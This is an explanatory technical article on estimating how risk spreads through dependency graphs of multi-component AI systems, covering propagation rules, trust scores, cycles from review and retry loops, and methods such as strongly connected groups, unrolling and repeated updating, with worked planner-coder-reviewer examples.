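# Propagating Risk Through Cyclic Dependency Graphs in Multi-Component AI Systems

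## What does it mean for risk to pass from one AI component to another?

Many AI products consist of several parts that work on one another's output. In a coding assistant, one language model may plan a change, a second may write the code and a third may review it, while a search tool and a database supply all three with information. A mistake in the plan can end up in the code, and a mistake in the code can get past the review. Risk propagation is the attempt to quantify how mistakes spread, and in particular to work out how much of the harm one part may cause comes from faults in the parts it relies on.

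The usual method treats the system as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The analyst estimates the risk of the parts that rely on nothing else, then passes a share of it along the arrows until every part has a figure. This works as long as no part relies, directly or through others, on its own output. Once the reviewer sends comments back to the planner, the analyst has no part to start from.

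### Components, edges and two kinds of risk

A component is one point in the graph: a model, an agent (a model that can take actions, usually through tools), a tool, a data store or a human reviewer. The analyst decides how finely to divide the system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content moderation service, which an outside auditor sees as one component and someone with internal access sees as a model, filters, review queues and customization layers. The choice affects the result, because a graph that shows the whole service as a single point leaves out whatever passes between the filters and the queues.

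A dependency edge is an arrow from a component to one that uses its output, and risk travels in the direction of the arrow. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for how financial institutions could keep track of their AI agents, draws an edge whenever one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent calls a search tool, the arrow runs from the tool to the agent, because the tool's errors flow to the agent even though the agent makes the call.

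A component's own risk is the expected harm, or the failure probability, it would have if everything it relied on were sound. Its inherited risk is the additional risk it gets from its dependencies. The transmission weight of an edge is the fraction of upstream risk that the edge passes on.

A component's own risk is harder to separate from its inherited risk in practice than in the definition. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) examines failures in multi-agent systems that write code, and attributes 113 of them (75.3%) to the coding agent not properly implementing a logically correct plan. In one case, the planner told the coder to remove all duplicates without explaining what counted as a duplicate. All of this risk is the coder's own if a plan only has to be correct to count as sound, but some of it is inherited if a sound plan must leave the coder nothing to guess.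 Changing the edge weight does not help, because the weight multiplies the planner's risk, and if that risk is zero, the coder inherits none at any weight.

Neumann and Singh describe a harder case. An employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and a formal report on the employee is filed. Each component may have done roughly what its makers intended. Every rule below starts from the components' own risks, so if those are all zero, the calculated risk of the whole chain is zero too. An analyst who expects interactions of this kind has to add them by hand to a component's own risk, most naturally at the component where the inputs are combined.

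### Expected harm

In the EU's AI Act, risk means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply and add. *Delegation Risk*, an online framework for budgeting the harm that AI systems may cause, does this over a list of harm modes, which are the specific ways in which a component can do damage:

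expected harm = Σ P(harm mode) × damage(harm mode)

In the framework's main example, a summarizing agent has a 2% chance of misrepresenting a paper, which would cost $5,000, and a 0.1% chance of leaking proprietary data, which would cost $50,000. Its expected harm is $100 + $50 = $150.

The probability of harm covers two separate events: the component fails, and the failure does damage. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, pull them apart:

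expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is its severity, and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. Without harm there is no loss, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm can only follow a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability that a failure leads to harm. The formula also requires that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails.

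Human oversight affects risk through the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah show that this factor equals the probability that a failed output is executed, provided that harm requires execution and that executing a failed output always does harm. A company can estimate this probability, for instance by feeding known bad outputs into the system and recording how many are executed.

Srivastava and Sah's illustration is weaker than their proof. It uses the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They put the automation level at about 0.9 and the maximum exposure at 500 million dollars, then solve 440 = P(F) × 0.9 × 500 to get a failure probability of about 0.98. The calculation uses the automation level as if it were the probability that a failure leads to harm. It also treats one actual loss as an average, although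 the probability of a failure cannot be determined from a single occurrence.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a later method for evaluating whole AI systems, loosens both assumptions. A now stands for the complete configured system, including its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, and every factor may depend on it:

expected loss = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Harm from misuse and harm from behavior that meets every requirement are each calculated separately. Srivastava also asks for at least one severe but plausible stress scenario wherever the possible consequences are grave, because expected harm is an average and can hide a rare, large loss. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 million has an expected loss of only $150.

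The same split applies to a transmission weight, which combines the chance that a fault is passed on with the change in damage when it is. A weight of 0.5 from planner to coder may mean that the coder builds on half of the faulty plans and the damage from each stays the same. It may also mean that the coder builds on one faulty plan in ten, and each does five times as much damage once it is in the code. The expected loss in dollars is the same in both cases. A model of failure probabilities would use weights of 0.5 and 0.1, because it counts only the chance of passing the fault on. Weights in such a model therefore cannot exceed 1, whereas a weight on expected harm can be any non-negative number.

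### Adding risk up along the edges

The additive rule gives each component its own risk plus a weighted share of the total risk of everything directly upstream:

rᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ, or for all components at once, r = b + Wr

Component i has its own risk bᵢ and total risk rᵢ. The transmission weight from component j to component i is wᵢⱼ, and the matrix W holds all the weights.

Suppose that a planner, a coder and a reviewer have own risks of 10, 20 and 5 dollars per batch of tasks. The weight from planner to coder is 0.5 and from coder to reviewer 0.6. Working downstream:

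- Planner: 10
- Coder: 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25
- Reviewer: 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 20

The reviewer's 20 dollars of risk include 5 from its own faults, 12 from the coder's (0.6 × 20) and 3 from the planner's (0.6 × 0.5 × 10). The reviewer's risk is lower than the coder's because the reviewer stops 40% of the harm that reaches it and adds little of its own.

The additive rule assumes that harm passes between components in fixed proportion, so doubling the planner's risk doubles the risk the coder inherits from it. The faults can be correlated, because average harms add regardless of correlation. But the harms from different upstream components must not overlap. If two faults would each ruin the same file, the rule counts the loss twice when both occur, although the file is ruined only once.

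The three totals add up to 55 dollars, but the components' own risks add up to only 35. The other 20 dollars are risk counted again as it passes from one component to the next. The planner's 10 dollars add 5 to the coder's total and 3 to the reviewer's, and the coder's own 20 dollars add 12 to the reviewer's. The right figure for the whole system depends on where the damage happens. If no harm can occur until the code leaves the reviewer, the planner's and coder's totals describe harm that hasn't happened yet, and the system's risk is the reviewer's total of 20 dollars. If every fault does its full damage where it arises, and the weights only describe how the same damage shows up in later components, the system's risk is 35 dollars. The sum of 55 is correct only if each step causes new damage, for example because a bad plan wastes first the planner's time, then the coder's and then the reviewer's.

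Srivastava states that expected losses can be added, even if they are not independent, as long as the analyst counts no loss twice. If the amount of overlap is unknown and only the largest of any overlapping losses counts, the combined figure lies between the largest single expected loss and the sum, or between 25 and 55 dollars in the example. This range assumes that all three totals are losses someone actually bears, so it excludes the 20 dollars that apply when harm occurs only at the exit. Double counting is an old problem in risk analysis. *Efficiently computing the likelihoods of cyclically interdependent risk scenarios* describes company-wide assessments as often biased because analysts enter a risk shared by several assets once for each asset.

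Narayanan and Nagaraj try to limit the problem by counting upstream components instead of following weights. Each upstream agent that has failed its tests adds 15 points to the score of every agent downstream of it, however many routes connect them. Each upstream agent that is blocked because of a failure further up adds 5. One fault can still count several times. In their simulation of 17 agents, a single failure in a trade execution agent adds 25 points to the score of a report-formatting agent three steps away: 15 for the failed agent and 5 for each of the two blocked agents in between. They use the points only to describe severity, and block an agent if anything upstream of it has failed.

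### Failure probabilities

Probabilities need a different rule, because adding them can produce a total above 1. The common choice is noisy-OR, under which a component fails if its own fault or any one of several independent upstream faults takes effect. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, apply it to hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, that spread between language-model agents:

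pᵢ = 1 − (1 − bᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 − wᵢⱼ pⱼ)

The first bracket is the chance that the component makes no mistake of its own. Each other bracket is the chance that one upstream component does not infect it. Multiplying them gives the chance that the component does not fail, and subtracting the product from 1 gives its probability of failure.

Suppose the planner, coder and reviewer have own failure probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, with the same weights as before. The coder's total is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24, compared with 0.25 under the additive rule. Addition counts twice the 0.01 chance that the coder both makes its own mistake and picks one up from the planner. The reviewer's total is about 0.187 instead of 0.20. The two rules nearly agree when the probabilities are small and there are few edges, and the difference grows as either increases.

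*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) lists the two conditions for noisy-OR. Each cause has some probability of being enough to produce the effect by itself, and that probability does not change when other causes are present. Under these conditions, the analyst needs far fewer numbers. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) uses the example of late growth in an apple tree, which may result from late pruning, late fertilization or a warm fall. A full description needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of causes. Noisy-OR needs one number per cause, plus a base rate for all other causes, which here represents the component's own risk. For a component with ten upstream neighbors, noisy-OR reduces the count from 1,024 numbers to 11.

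The independence condition is doubtful when agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose two upstream agents each fail 10% of the time, always together, and pass on every failure. Noisy-OR gives a 19% chance of infection, but the true chance is 10%. Noisy-OR can instead underestimate the risk if causes reinforce each other, for example when a downstream agent usually rejects a false claim from one upstream agent but accepts it from two.

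Noisy-OR also doesn't allow good input to reduce risk, because a component's total risk can never fall below its own risk. Lin and colleagues train the own-risk part of their model on whether each agent hallucinates before any communication, and the transmission weights on what happens afterwards. But an agent that has received no input is not quite the same as an agent whose inputs are all sound. A coder with a good plan will probably do better than a coder with none, in which case own risk measured without the plan would be too high.

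### The worst upstream input

A third approach ignores all upstream components except the riskiest. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, a system for maintaining libraries of reusable procedures ("skills") that agents draw on, score each skill as follows:

rᵢ = (1 − α) bᵢ + α maxⱼ rⱼ

The constant α, which is between 0 and 1 and the same for every edge, sets how much the upstream score counts. The rule is based on the idea that a skill can become unsafe if any one of its required inputs is unreliable. That is plausible when every input is necessary, but the rule does not distinguish a skill with one bad input from one with five equally bad inputs.

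These scores are neither dollar amounts nor probabilities. Suppose α = 0.5, the planner, coder and reviewer have own scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the planner keeps its own score because it has nothing upstream. The coder's score then falls to 0.15 because the formula averages it with the planner's lower score, and the reviewer's rises to 0.10. The formula therefore has no exact counterpart to inherited risk that adds to a component's own. Song and colleagues add an automatic check to any skill that lacks one and scores above a threshold. Averaging can change which skills get a check: with a threshold of 0.18, the coder would exceed it on its own score of 0.20 but not on its combined score of 0.15.

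Analysts of other large organizations have arrived at much the same three families of rules. *Evaluating cyclic risk propagation through an organization*, by Gallagher, Fenn and Hall, compares a rule based on the worst support, a rule that multiplies reliabilities, and a "Leontief" rule that adds up all direct and indirect contributions. It finds the multiplicative rule the least sensitive to variation in its inputs, and applies the framework to the United States Air Force in future combat scenarios. Low sensitivity helps when the inputs are guesses, as they mostly are for AI components, but it does not show that the resulting figures are accurate.

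### Trust is not expected harm

Some frameworks put trust scores on the edges instead of transmission weights. The Delegation Risk framework's *Glossary* describes a trust level as an assessment of how reliable and aligned an actor is, distinct from delegation risk, which is an expected cost in dollars per period. The edges also run from whoever delegates a task to whoever carries it out, which is opposite to the direction in which risk travels.

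*Risk Inheritance Algorithms*, another page of the framework, gives four rules for trust along a chain and a PageRank-style score for whole networks. In its example, a principal trusts a coordinator at 0.8, and the coordinator trusts an executor at 0.7.

| Rule | Calculation | Trust in the executor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 | Each stage is an independent filter |
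| Minimum | min(0.8, 0.7) | 0.70 | Only the weakest link matters |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 + 0.7) | 0.75 | Links balance out, with a penalty for inequality |
| Discounted | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.50 | Each extra step adds doubt of its own |

The page recommends multiplication for safety-critical systems as the most conservative choice, although the discounted rule gives a lower figure in the same example. The harmonic mean gives the chain a higher trust score than its weakest link, which is hard to defend when that link is the executor that does the work. Multiplication at least has a clear meaning, and *Risk Inheritance Calculator* recommends it where trust is the probability of correct behavior and failures are independent.

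When several paths lead to the same executor, one option on the page combines their trust values as if the paths were independent. Two coordinators with a path trust of 0.56 each would then give 1 − 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.81. But the paths are not independent, because both rely on the same executor. If that executor behaves correctly 70% of the time, the combined trust cannot exceed 0.70, however many coordinators there are.

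The framework's main example shows what happens when trust and expected harm are mixed. A research assistant consists of a coordinator with an expected harm of $520, the summarizer from above with $150, and a code deployer with $1,100, of which $1,000 comes from buggy code and $100 from malicious code. The total is $1,770. Because it adds only each component's own risks, not the risks inherited from other components, it avoids double counting unless two entries describe the same incident. That may be the case here, because $500 of the coordinator's expected harm comes from granting excessive permissions, which could be how malicious code gets deployed.

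*Delegation Risk* then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments and reports a new total of 671 dollars. The verifier lowers the malicious-code entry from 100 dollars to 1, but the new total also omits the 1,000 dollars for buggy code without explanation. With that entry restored, the total is 1,671 dollars, and the verifier saves 99 dollars.

The framework also estimates how much of the deployer's risk the human at the top inherits. The human trusts the coordinator at 0.95 and the coordinator trusts the deployer at 0.85, which multiply to 0.8075. The page puts the share of potential damage from the deployer's harm modes that propagates back to the human at about 19%, which is evidently 1 − 0.8075, or 0.1925. If trust is the probability of correct behavior, this is the probability that at least one of the two links fails, not a share of the damage. Taken literally, 19% of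 the potential damage would be about $196,000, since the two harm modes could cost $1,020,000 together. Applied to the expected harm of $1,100, it would be about $212, but the $1,100 already includes the probability of each harm mode, so the calculation would discount for probability twice.

If both trust scores are raised to 1, the human's inherited share falls to zero, even though the deployer still has a 5% chance of shipping buggy code at a cost of 20,000 dollars. By the glossary's definition, someone who delegates through a coordinator inherits exposure to the deployer's harm modes. A human who pays for both the downtime from buggy code and the breach from malicious code therefore carries the full 1,100 dollars, less whatever the coordinator catches. Estimating that reduction would require a measured transmission weight.

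## Where do cycles come from, and can they be removed before the calculation?

The calculations above all started from a component that relied on nothing else. In many AI systems, some components have no such starting point because a chain of dependency edges leads from them back to themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes most agent systems in production as graphs with loops for retrying a step. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 run on an agent loop, in which one model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again.

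### How AI systems come to depend on their own output

The most familiar cycle is review and revision. A reviewer comments on the code, the coder changes it, and the reviewer reads it again. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026) audits 2,266 requests for workflows that contain a loop. About 81% mention refining or correcting something, and 52% mention verifying or checking (some mention both). *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research pipeline in which a verifying agent always sends the work back to an analyzing agent, so the exchange never ends. The example is based on an incident in which one run cost $47,000, while a run that stopped properly should have cost less than $50.

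Debate also creates cycles, because each agent reads the others' last arguments before writing its next one, which puts every debater upstream of every other. In mutual delegation, an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, which can hand some of it back or call the first agent as a tool. Strictly speaking, even a simple call to a search tool is a cycle, because the tool uses the agent's query and the agent uses the tool's results. Analysts usually leave out the edge for the query, which is reasonable if a bad query counts as the agent's own fault.

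Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 repositories of agent software for loops that have no reliable limit. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects:

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
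| Messages that re-enter an agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluator feedback or repeated agent runs | 5 |

The table covers only loops without an effective limit, so it doesn't show how common each type is overall. A type that developers nearly always limit would be rare in the table even if most systems used it.

A loop in the program also does not always create a cycle in the dependency graph. In one of the confirmed cases, a planner calls a model repeatedly until a parser accepts the plan. If every attempt starts from the same prompt, the second attempt does not depend on the first, and the loop only samples repeatedly from the same source. In another case, the program adds the model's search request and the tool's response to the message history, and the model receives both on its next call, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

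Shared memory can create cycles between agents that never call each other. If the planner, coder and reviewer only read from the coding assistant's database, the database is upstream of all three. Once the coder saves notes there, the coder's mistakes can reach the planner through the database and return to the coder in the next plan. Chen and colleagues' analyzer records reads and writes of shared data separately from the edges between steps, so an analyst who copied only the edges between steps would miss this cycle.

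Some cycles run through the outside world, and engineers knew about them well before language-model agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the data it later learns from, as when a recommender trains on clicks on items it recommended. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews, so a change to either affects what users click on in both. The two systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models trade on the same stock market.

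Such loops can take months to complete, and no single program contains all of their edges, so the analyst has to add the training data or the market as a component to make them visible. Sculley and colleagues also warn of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge and can close a loop missing from the graph. They suggest weakening direct loops by adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes this kind of feedback as repeated learning in an environment that comes to depend on the learner, and links it to growing errors.

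### The worked example with a cycle

Suppose that the reviewer now sends comments to the coder, and that this edge has a transmission weight of 0.6. The other numbers stay the same. Under the additive rule:

- Planner: 10
- Coder: 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × reviewer = 25 + 0.6 × reviewer
- Reviewer: 5 + 0.6 × coder

The planner's figure is still available immediately, but the coder's and reviewer's figures each depend on the other, so neither can be calculated first. If the comments went to the planner instead, none of the three figures could be calculated first.

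With only two unknowns, we can substitute the reviewer's equation into the coder's to get coder = 28 + 0.36 × coder, where 0.36 is the loop gain, the product of the two weights around the cycle. The coder's risk is therefore 28 / 0.64 = 43.75 dollars, and the reviewer's is 31.25 dollars. We can judge the shortcuts below against these figures.

The reviewer's risk was only 20 dollars before the new edge, so adding the revision loop raises the risk in the model, even though revision is meant to remove mistakes. This happens because an edge with a positive weight can only add risk. To account for the errors the loop corrects, an analyst has to lower the components' own risks or the other weights, ideally by measuring them while the loop is running.

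### Finding the parts that need special treatment

A strongly connected group consists of a component and all the others that it can reach along the edges and that can also reach it. The coder and reviewer form one group, and the planner forms a group by itself, since no edge leads back to it. The groups always form an acyclic graph, because the components of any groups on a cycle could all reach one another, which would make them a single group.

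The analyst can therefore still work from upstream to downstream, one group at a time. The ordinary rule applies to a single component without an edge to itself. Only a group that contains a cycle needs another method, and by then the analyst has already calculated the risk of everything upstream of it, like the 5 dollars that the coder inherits from the planner.

The standard way to find the groups is an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972. It follows the edges from a starting component as far as they go, numbers the components in the order it reaches them and puts them on a list. For each component, it keeps track of the lowest-numbered component on the list to which it has found a path back. If that is the component itself, this component and everything after it on the list form a group, and the algorithm takes them off.

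In the example, the planner gets number 1, the coder 2 and the reviewer 3. The reviewer's only edge leads back to the coder, so the lowest number either can reach is 2. Because that is the coder's own number, the two come off the list together. No path leads from them back to the planner, so it comes off alone. The algorithm looks at each edge once, so it is fast even for large graphs. It finds the downstream groups first, so the analyst reverses its output before calculating risk.

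Hou et al. and Chen et al. both use strongly connected groups to look for loops that never stop. For risk calculations, this method saves work only if the groups are small. If the coder writes to the shared database, the planner, coder, reviewer and database form one group, leaving only the search tool outside.

### Forbidding cycles

The simplest solution is to build systems without cycles. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Software Dependency Patterns* page adopts this rule from software engineering and includes a short program that checks who delegates to whom. The program accepts a principal who delegates to both an agent and a verifier, but stops with an error if the agent and verifier delegate to each other. The page's reasons are mainly about authority. In a cycle, it is unclear who decides, verification can go on forever, and each party can blame the other.

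The page recommends that the principal appoint both the agent and the verifier, that the agent send its output to the verifier, and that the verifier report to the principal. Delegation then runs in one direction, but risk may still travel in a cycle. If the principal uses the report to give the agent new instructions, a mistake by the verifier can reach the agent and return to the verifier in the agent's next output. The ban makes clear who is in charge, but an analyst still has to check the dependency graph for cycles. *Risk Inheritance Algorithms*, another page of the framework, suggests treating trust like electric current, partly because that method can handle cycles.

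Designers of agent networks often impose the same restriction. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses acyclic networks so that information cannot flow backward and nobody has to design a way to break cycles for each task. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still defines a multi-agent workflow as an acyclic graph whose agents run in order from upstream to downstream. *AnyMAC* (2025) objects that the restriction limits the possible designs and prevents a system from consulting the same agent twice.

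Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what the restriction costs. In their forward-only workflow, agents could repeat the current subtask but never return to an earlier one. In their cyclic workflows, any subtask could lead to any other. One kind of cyclic workflow was drawn up for each task, while the other was generic and served a whole benchmark. They also tested a single agent working alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each completed:

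| Benchmark | Single agent | Forward only | Cyclic, per task | Cyclic, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 33.8 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| TextCraft, depth 2 (crafting items) | 94.3 | 88.0 | 85.2 | 93.9 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 82.5 | 61.0 | 50.4 | 71.5 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 36.4 |
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 12.4 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

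On the household tasks, forbidding cycles lowered scores by 12 to 14 percentage points. An agent often has to search again after looking in the wrong place, and the successful cyclic runs needed slightly fewer tool calls. On TextCraft, where the order of the steps is mostly fixed, the forward-only workflow beat the per-task cyclic one at every depth, but it never beat the generic one. The differences on Finance-Agent are too small to mean much. All of these runs used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, because stronger models left too little room for improvement. Forbidding cycles could affect current models quite differently.

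The single agent did best on TextCraft, but it also contains a cycle because it reads the results of its own earlier actions. Banning cycles between agents doesn't remove these loops within each agent.

Wei proposes a stricter design, so far without a working implementation or experiments. The system follows a fixed acyclic plan. If a step fails, the system retries it, then attempts a local repair, and only then writes a new version of the plan. The design rules out some useful behavior, such as returning to an earlier step or trying two fixes at once and keeping whichever works first. It may also move the cycle into replanning instead of removing it. If the planner uses a diagnosis of why the last plan failed to write the next one, a wrong diagnosis carries over from one version to the next.

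### Deleting an edge

An analyst can also delete an edge from the graph without changing the system. Without the edge from reviewer to coder, the risks are again 25 dollars for the coder and 20 for the reviewer. Without the edge from coder to reviewer, the coder's risk is 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 28 dollars and the reviewer's is 5. The correct solution was 43.75 dollars for the coder and 31.25 for the reviewer, so the second deletion understates the reviewer's risk by 84%.

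Deleting an edge under the additive rule can only remove risk, so the resulting figure is a lower limit. That is of little use to someone who needs to know that a system is safe enough. There is also no obvious edge to delete. Removing the edge with the smallest weight does not settle the choice here, because the two weights are equal, and the results are very different depending on which edge is deleted.

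Deleting an edge from the graph is sound if the dependency is also removed from the system. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article that draws on work at Google, gives the example of senders that notify a controller about new data, which the controller then fetches from them. If the senders deliver the data directly, the controller no longer depends on them to answer a request, and the cycle is gone. The article also suggests splitting one component's functions between two. In the coding assistant, a separate repair agent could receive the reviewer's comments and pass the corrected code to the user. The graph would then run from coder to reviewer to repair agent. But nobody would review the repairs, and if the repair agent used the same model as the coder, the two might well make the same mistakes.

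### Merging a group into one component

Some cycles are part of how a system works. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* gives the example of workers that report to a controller, which assigns them new work. It recommends treating such a group as a single "supernode". Doing this for every strongly connected group produces an acyclic graph, for the reason given above.

The merged component still needs an own risk and a weight on each incoming edge. For the coder and reviewer, the equations give an own risk of about 26.56 dollars for the code that leaves the reviewer, and a weight of about 0.47 on the edge from the planner. With the planner's risk at 10 dollars, these give the expected total of 31.25 dollars. But finding the own risk and the weight required solving the cycle, so merging the components on paper saved no work.

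Merging is much more useful when a team can test the group as a whole. The team can give the coder and reviewer a set of sound plans, let them work until they finish, and estimate the harm from mistakes in the final code. This gives the pair's own risk without any estimate of the weights between them. A second test with faulty plans gives the weight on the edge from the planner. Testing the pair together also includes any benefit from the revision loop, which the separate weights could not represent.

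Merging the coder and reviewer loses detail. The team cannot tell from the merged figure whether a better coder or a better reviewer would reduce the risk more, and it has to test the pair again if it replaces either one. If another component uses the coder's first draft directly, that draft needs its own figure. If every agent reads from and writes to the same memory, the merged group may be the entire system, leaving no other components to propagate risk to.

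### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling replaces each component in a cycle with one copy per round. The reviewer's first copy passes its comments to the coder's second copy, so every edge points forward in time and the ordinary calculation works again. In the example, the planner's risk enters every round, because the coder keeps using the same plan:

| Round | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 20 |
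| 2 | 25 + 0.6 × 20 = 37 | 5 + 0.6 × 37 = 27.20 |
| 3 | 25 + 0.6 × 27.20 = 41.32 | 5 + 0.6 × 41.32 = 29.79 |

The numbers approach 43.75 and 31.25, the figures for a loop that never ends. If the assistant always stops after two rounds, 27.20 dollars is the better estimate for the code it delivers, and the algebraic solution is too high. If it runs longer, stopping the calculation after two rounds ignores the longer paths. Unrolling also lets the numbers change from round to round, for example if the reviewer finds most of the serious errors on the first reading.

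The method needs a reliable limit on the number of rounds. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* classifies all 2,266 requests in its audit as bounded or finite, but only 28% have wording about a condition or a stopping point, and a request to refine something does not include a number of rounds. The limit therefore has to come from the software that runs the agents. Popular frameworks have settings for this, but Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit on the turns within one agent call does not stop an evaluator from making that call repeatedly.

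Narayanan and Nagaraj require institutions to enforce a maximum number of rounds and to record it in their agent inventory. They give the size of the unrolled graph as the number of agents times this maximum. With 17 agents and five rounds, that would be 85 nodes, but only agents in a cycle need to be copied. If only two of the 17 form a cycle, 25 nodes are enough (15 + 2 × 5).

Their description of the edges needs correcting for loops of more than one agent. They connect each copy of an agent to the next copy of the same agent. In the coding assistant, this would carry the coder's old mistakes forward but not deliver the reviewer's comments to the coder. That requires an edge from the reviewer in one round to the coder in the next.

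### A blocking rule that needs an acyclic graph

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents at a bank, with 15 dependency edges between them. The four high-risk agents, which execute trades, make credit decisions, report on capital and add up portfolio risk, have no agents upstream. Six other agents are medium-risk and seven are low-risk. The blocking rule applies to an agent that passes its own behavioral test if any agent upstream of it, at any distance, has failed or is itself blocked.

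When the trade execution agent fails, the rule blocks exactly six others:

- the position limit monitor and the counterparty exposure calculator, which use the failed agent's output directly
- the agent that sends alerts about breached limits, an internal data retriever and a reference data lookup, which are two steps away
- the report formatter, which is three steps away

The other ten agents keep running, including the three remaining high-risk ones. An agent's own risk tier doesn't affect the decision, because otherwise the bank's most important agents would be blocked all the time.

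Six is the number of agents downstream of the failure. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that in an acyclic graph their rule always blocks exactly those agents, as long as those agents pass their own tests. The simulation therefore confirms that the program follows the rule. It ran no language models, and it can't show how often a faulty trading agent would mislead a limit monitor. The rule in effect gives every edge a transmission weight of 1. A separate part of the simulation monitors changes in the agents' reasoning and flags the failed agent and the six blocked ones. But the simulation itself had introduced the changes into those seven agents, so this isn't evidence that faults spread along the edges.

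The proof starts with any blocked agent. An agent upstream of it must have failed or be blocked. If that agent is blocked, the same reasoning applies to it, and so on upstream. In an acyclic graph this chain has to end, and it can only end at an agent that failed.

In a cycle, tracing a block back to its cause may never end. Suppose the rule is to block an agent exactly when something upstream of it has failed or is blocked, and agents A and B use each other's output and both pass their tests. The rule is satisfied if neither is blocked, because nothing upstream of either has failed or is blocked. It is also satisfied if both are blocked, because each is upstream of the other. The rule therefore permits shutting down both agents even though nothing has failed.

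One extra edge would cause the same problem in the simulated bank. If the trade execution agent read the alerts about breached limits, as would be natural, there would be a cycle from trade execution to the position limit monitor, to the alerting agent and back. With no failures anywhere, the rule would then allow either no blocked agents or seven (the three in the cycle and four downstream of them). Real failures would also spread further. A failure of the position limit monitor would block six agents instead of the current three.

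Unrolling removes the ambiguity, because the copies in the first round have nothing blocked upstream of them, but it can give one agent two statuses. Suppose the reviewer in the coding assistant fails its test. The coder's first copy may run because the first draft doesn't depend on the reviewer, but its second copy is blocked because it would use the reviewer's comments. This result is sensible, but an inventory with one status per agent cannot record it, so the institution has to decide whether the coder may run at all.

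A small change to the rule would make unrolling unnecessary for this purpose. If an agent is blocked only when something upstream has *failed*, the answer stays the same in an acyclic graph, and a cyclic graph also has only one answer. The change amounts to choosing the solution with the fewest blocked agents. *Distributed Approximation of Fixed-Points in Trust Structures* (Krukow and Twigg, 2005) similarly defines the overall state of trust in a network as the least of the solutions that satisfy everyone's local rules.

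## When does repeated updating settle on one answer?

An analyst can also leave the cycle in the graph, start from provisional figures and apply the propagation rule repeatedly until the figures stop changing. A set of figures that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Under some rules and weights, there is only one fixed point, and all starting figures lead to it. Under others, the result depends on the starting figures, or the figures grow without limit.

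### Adding up paths of every length

If the coding assistant's edge from reviewer to coder has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and all other inputs stay the same, the loop gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Substituting one equation into the other gives coder = 27.5 + 0.3 × coder, so the coder's risk is 27.5 / 0.7 = 39.29 dollars and the reviewer's is 28.57 dollars.

Repeated updating approaches the same figures. The table starts with the components' own risks, and each later round uses only the figures from the round before. The planner's risk stays at 10 dollars throughout.

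| Round | Added to coder | Coder | Added to reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20.00 | | 5.00 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 27.50 | 12.00 | 17.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 33.50 | 4.50 | 21.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 35.75 | 3.60 | 25.10 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 37.55 | 1.35 | 26.45 |

The first round adds risk that has crossed one edge. The coder receives 7.50 dollars, with 5 from the planner and 2.50 from the reviewer. The second round adds risk that has crossed two edges. The coder receives 6 dollars, which is the portion of its own 20 that passed to the reviewer and back (20 × 0.6 × 0.5).

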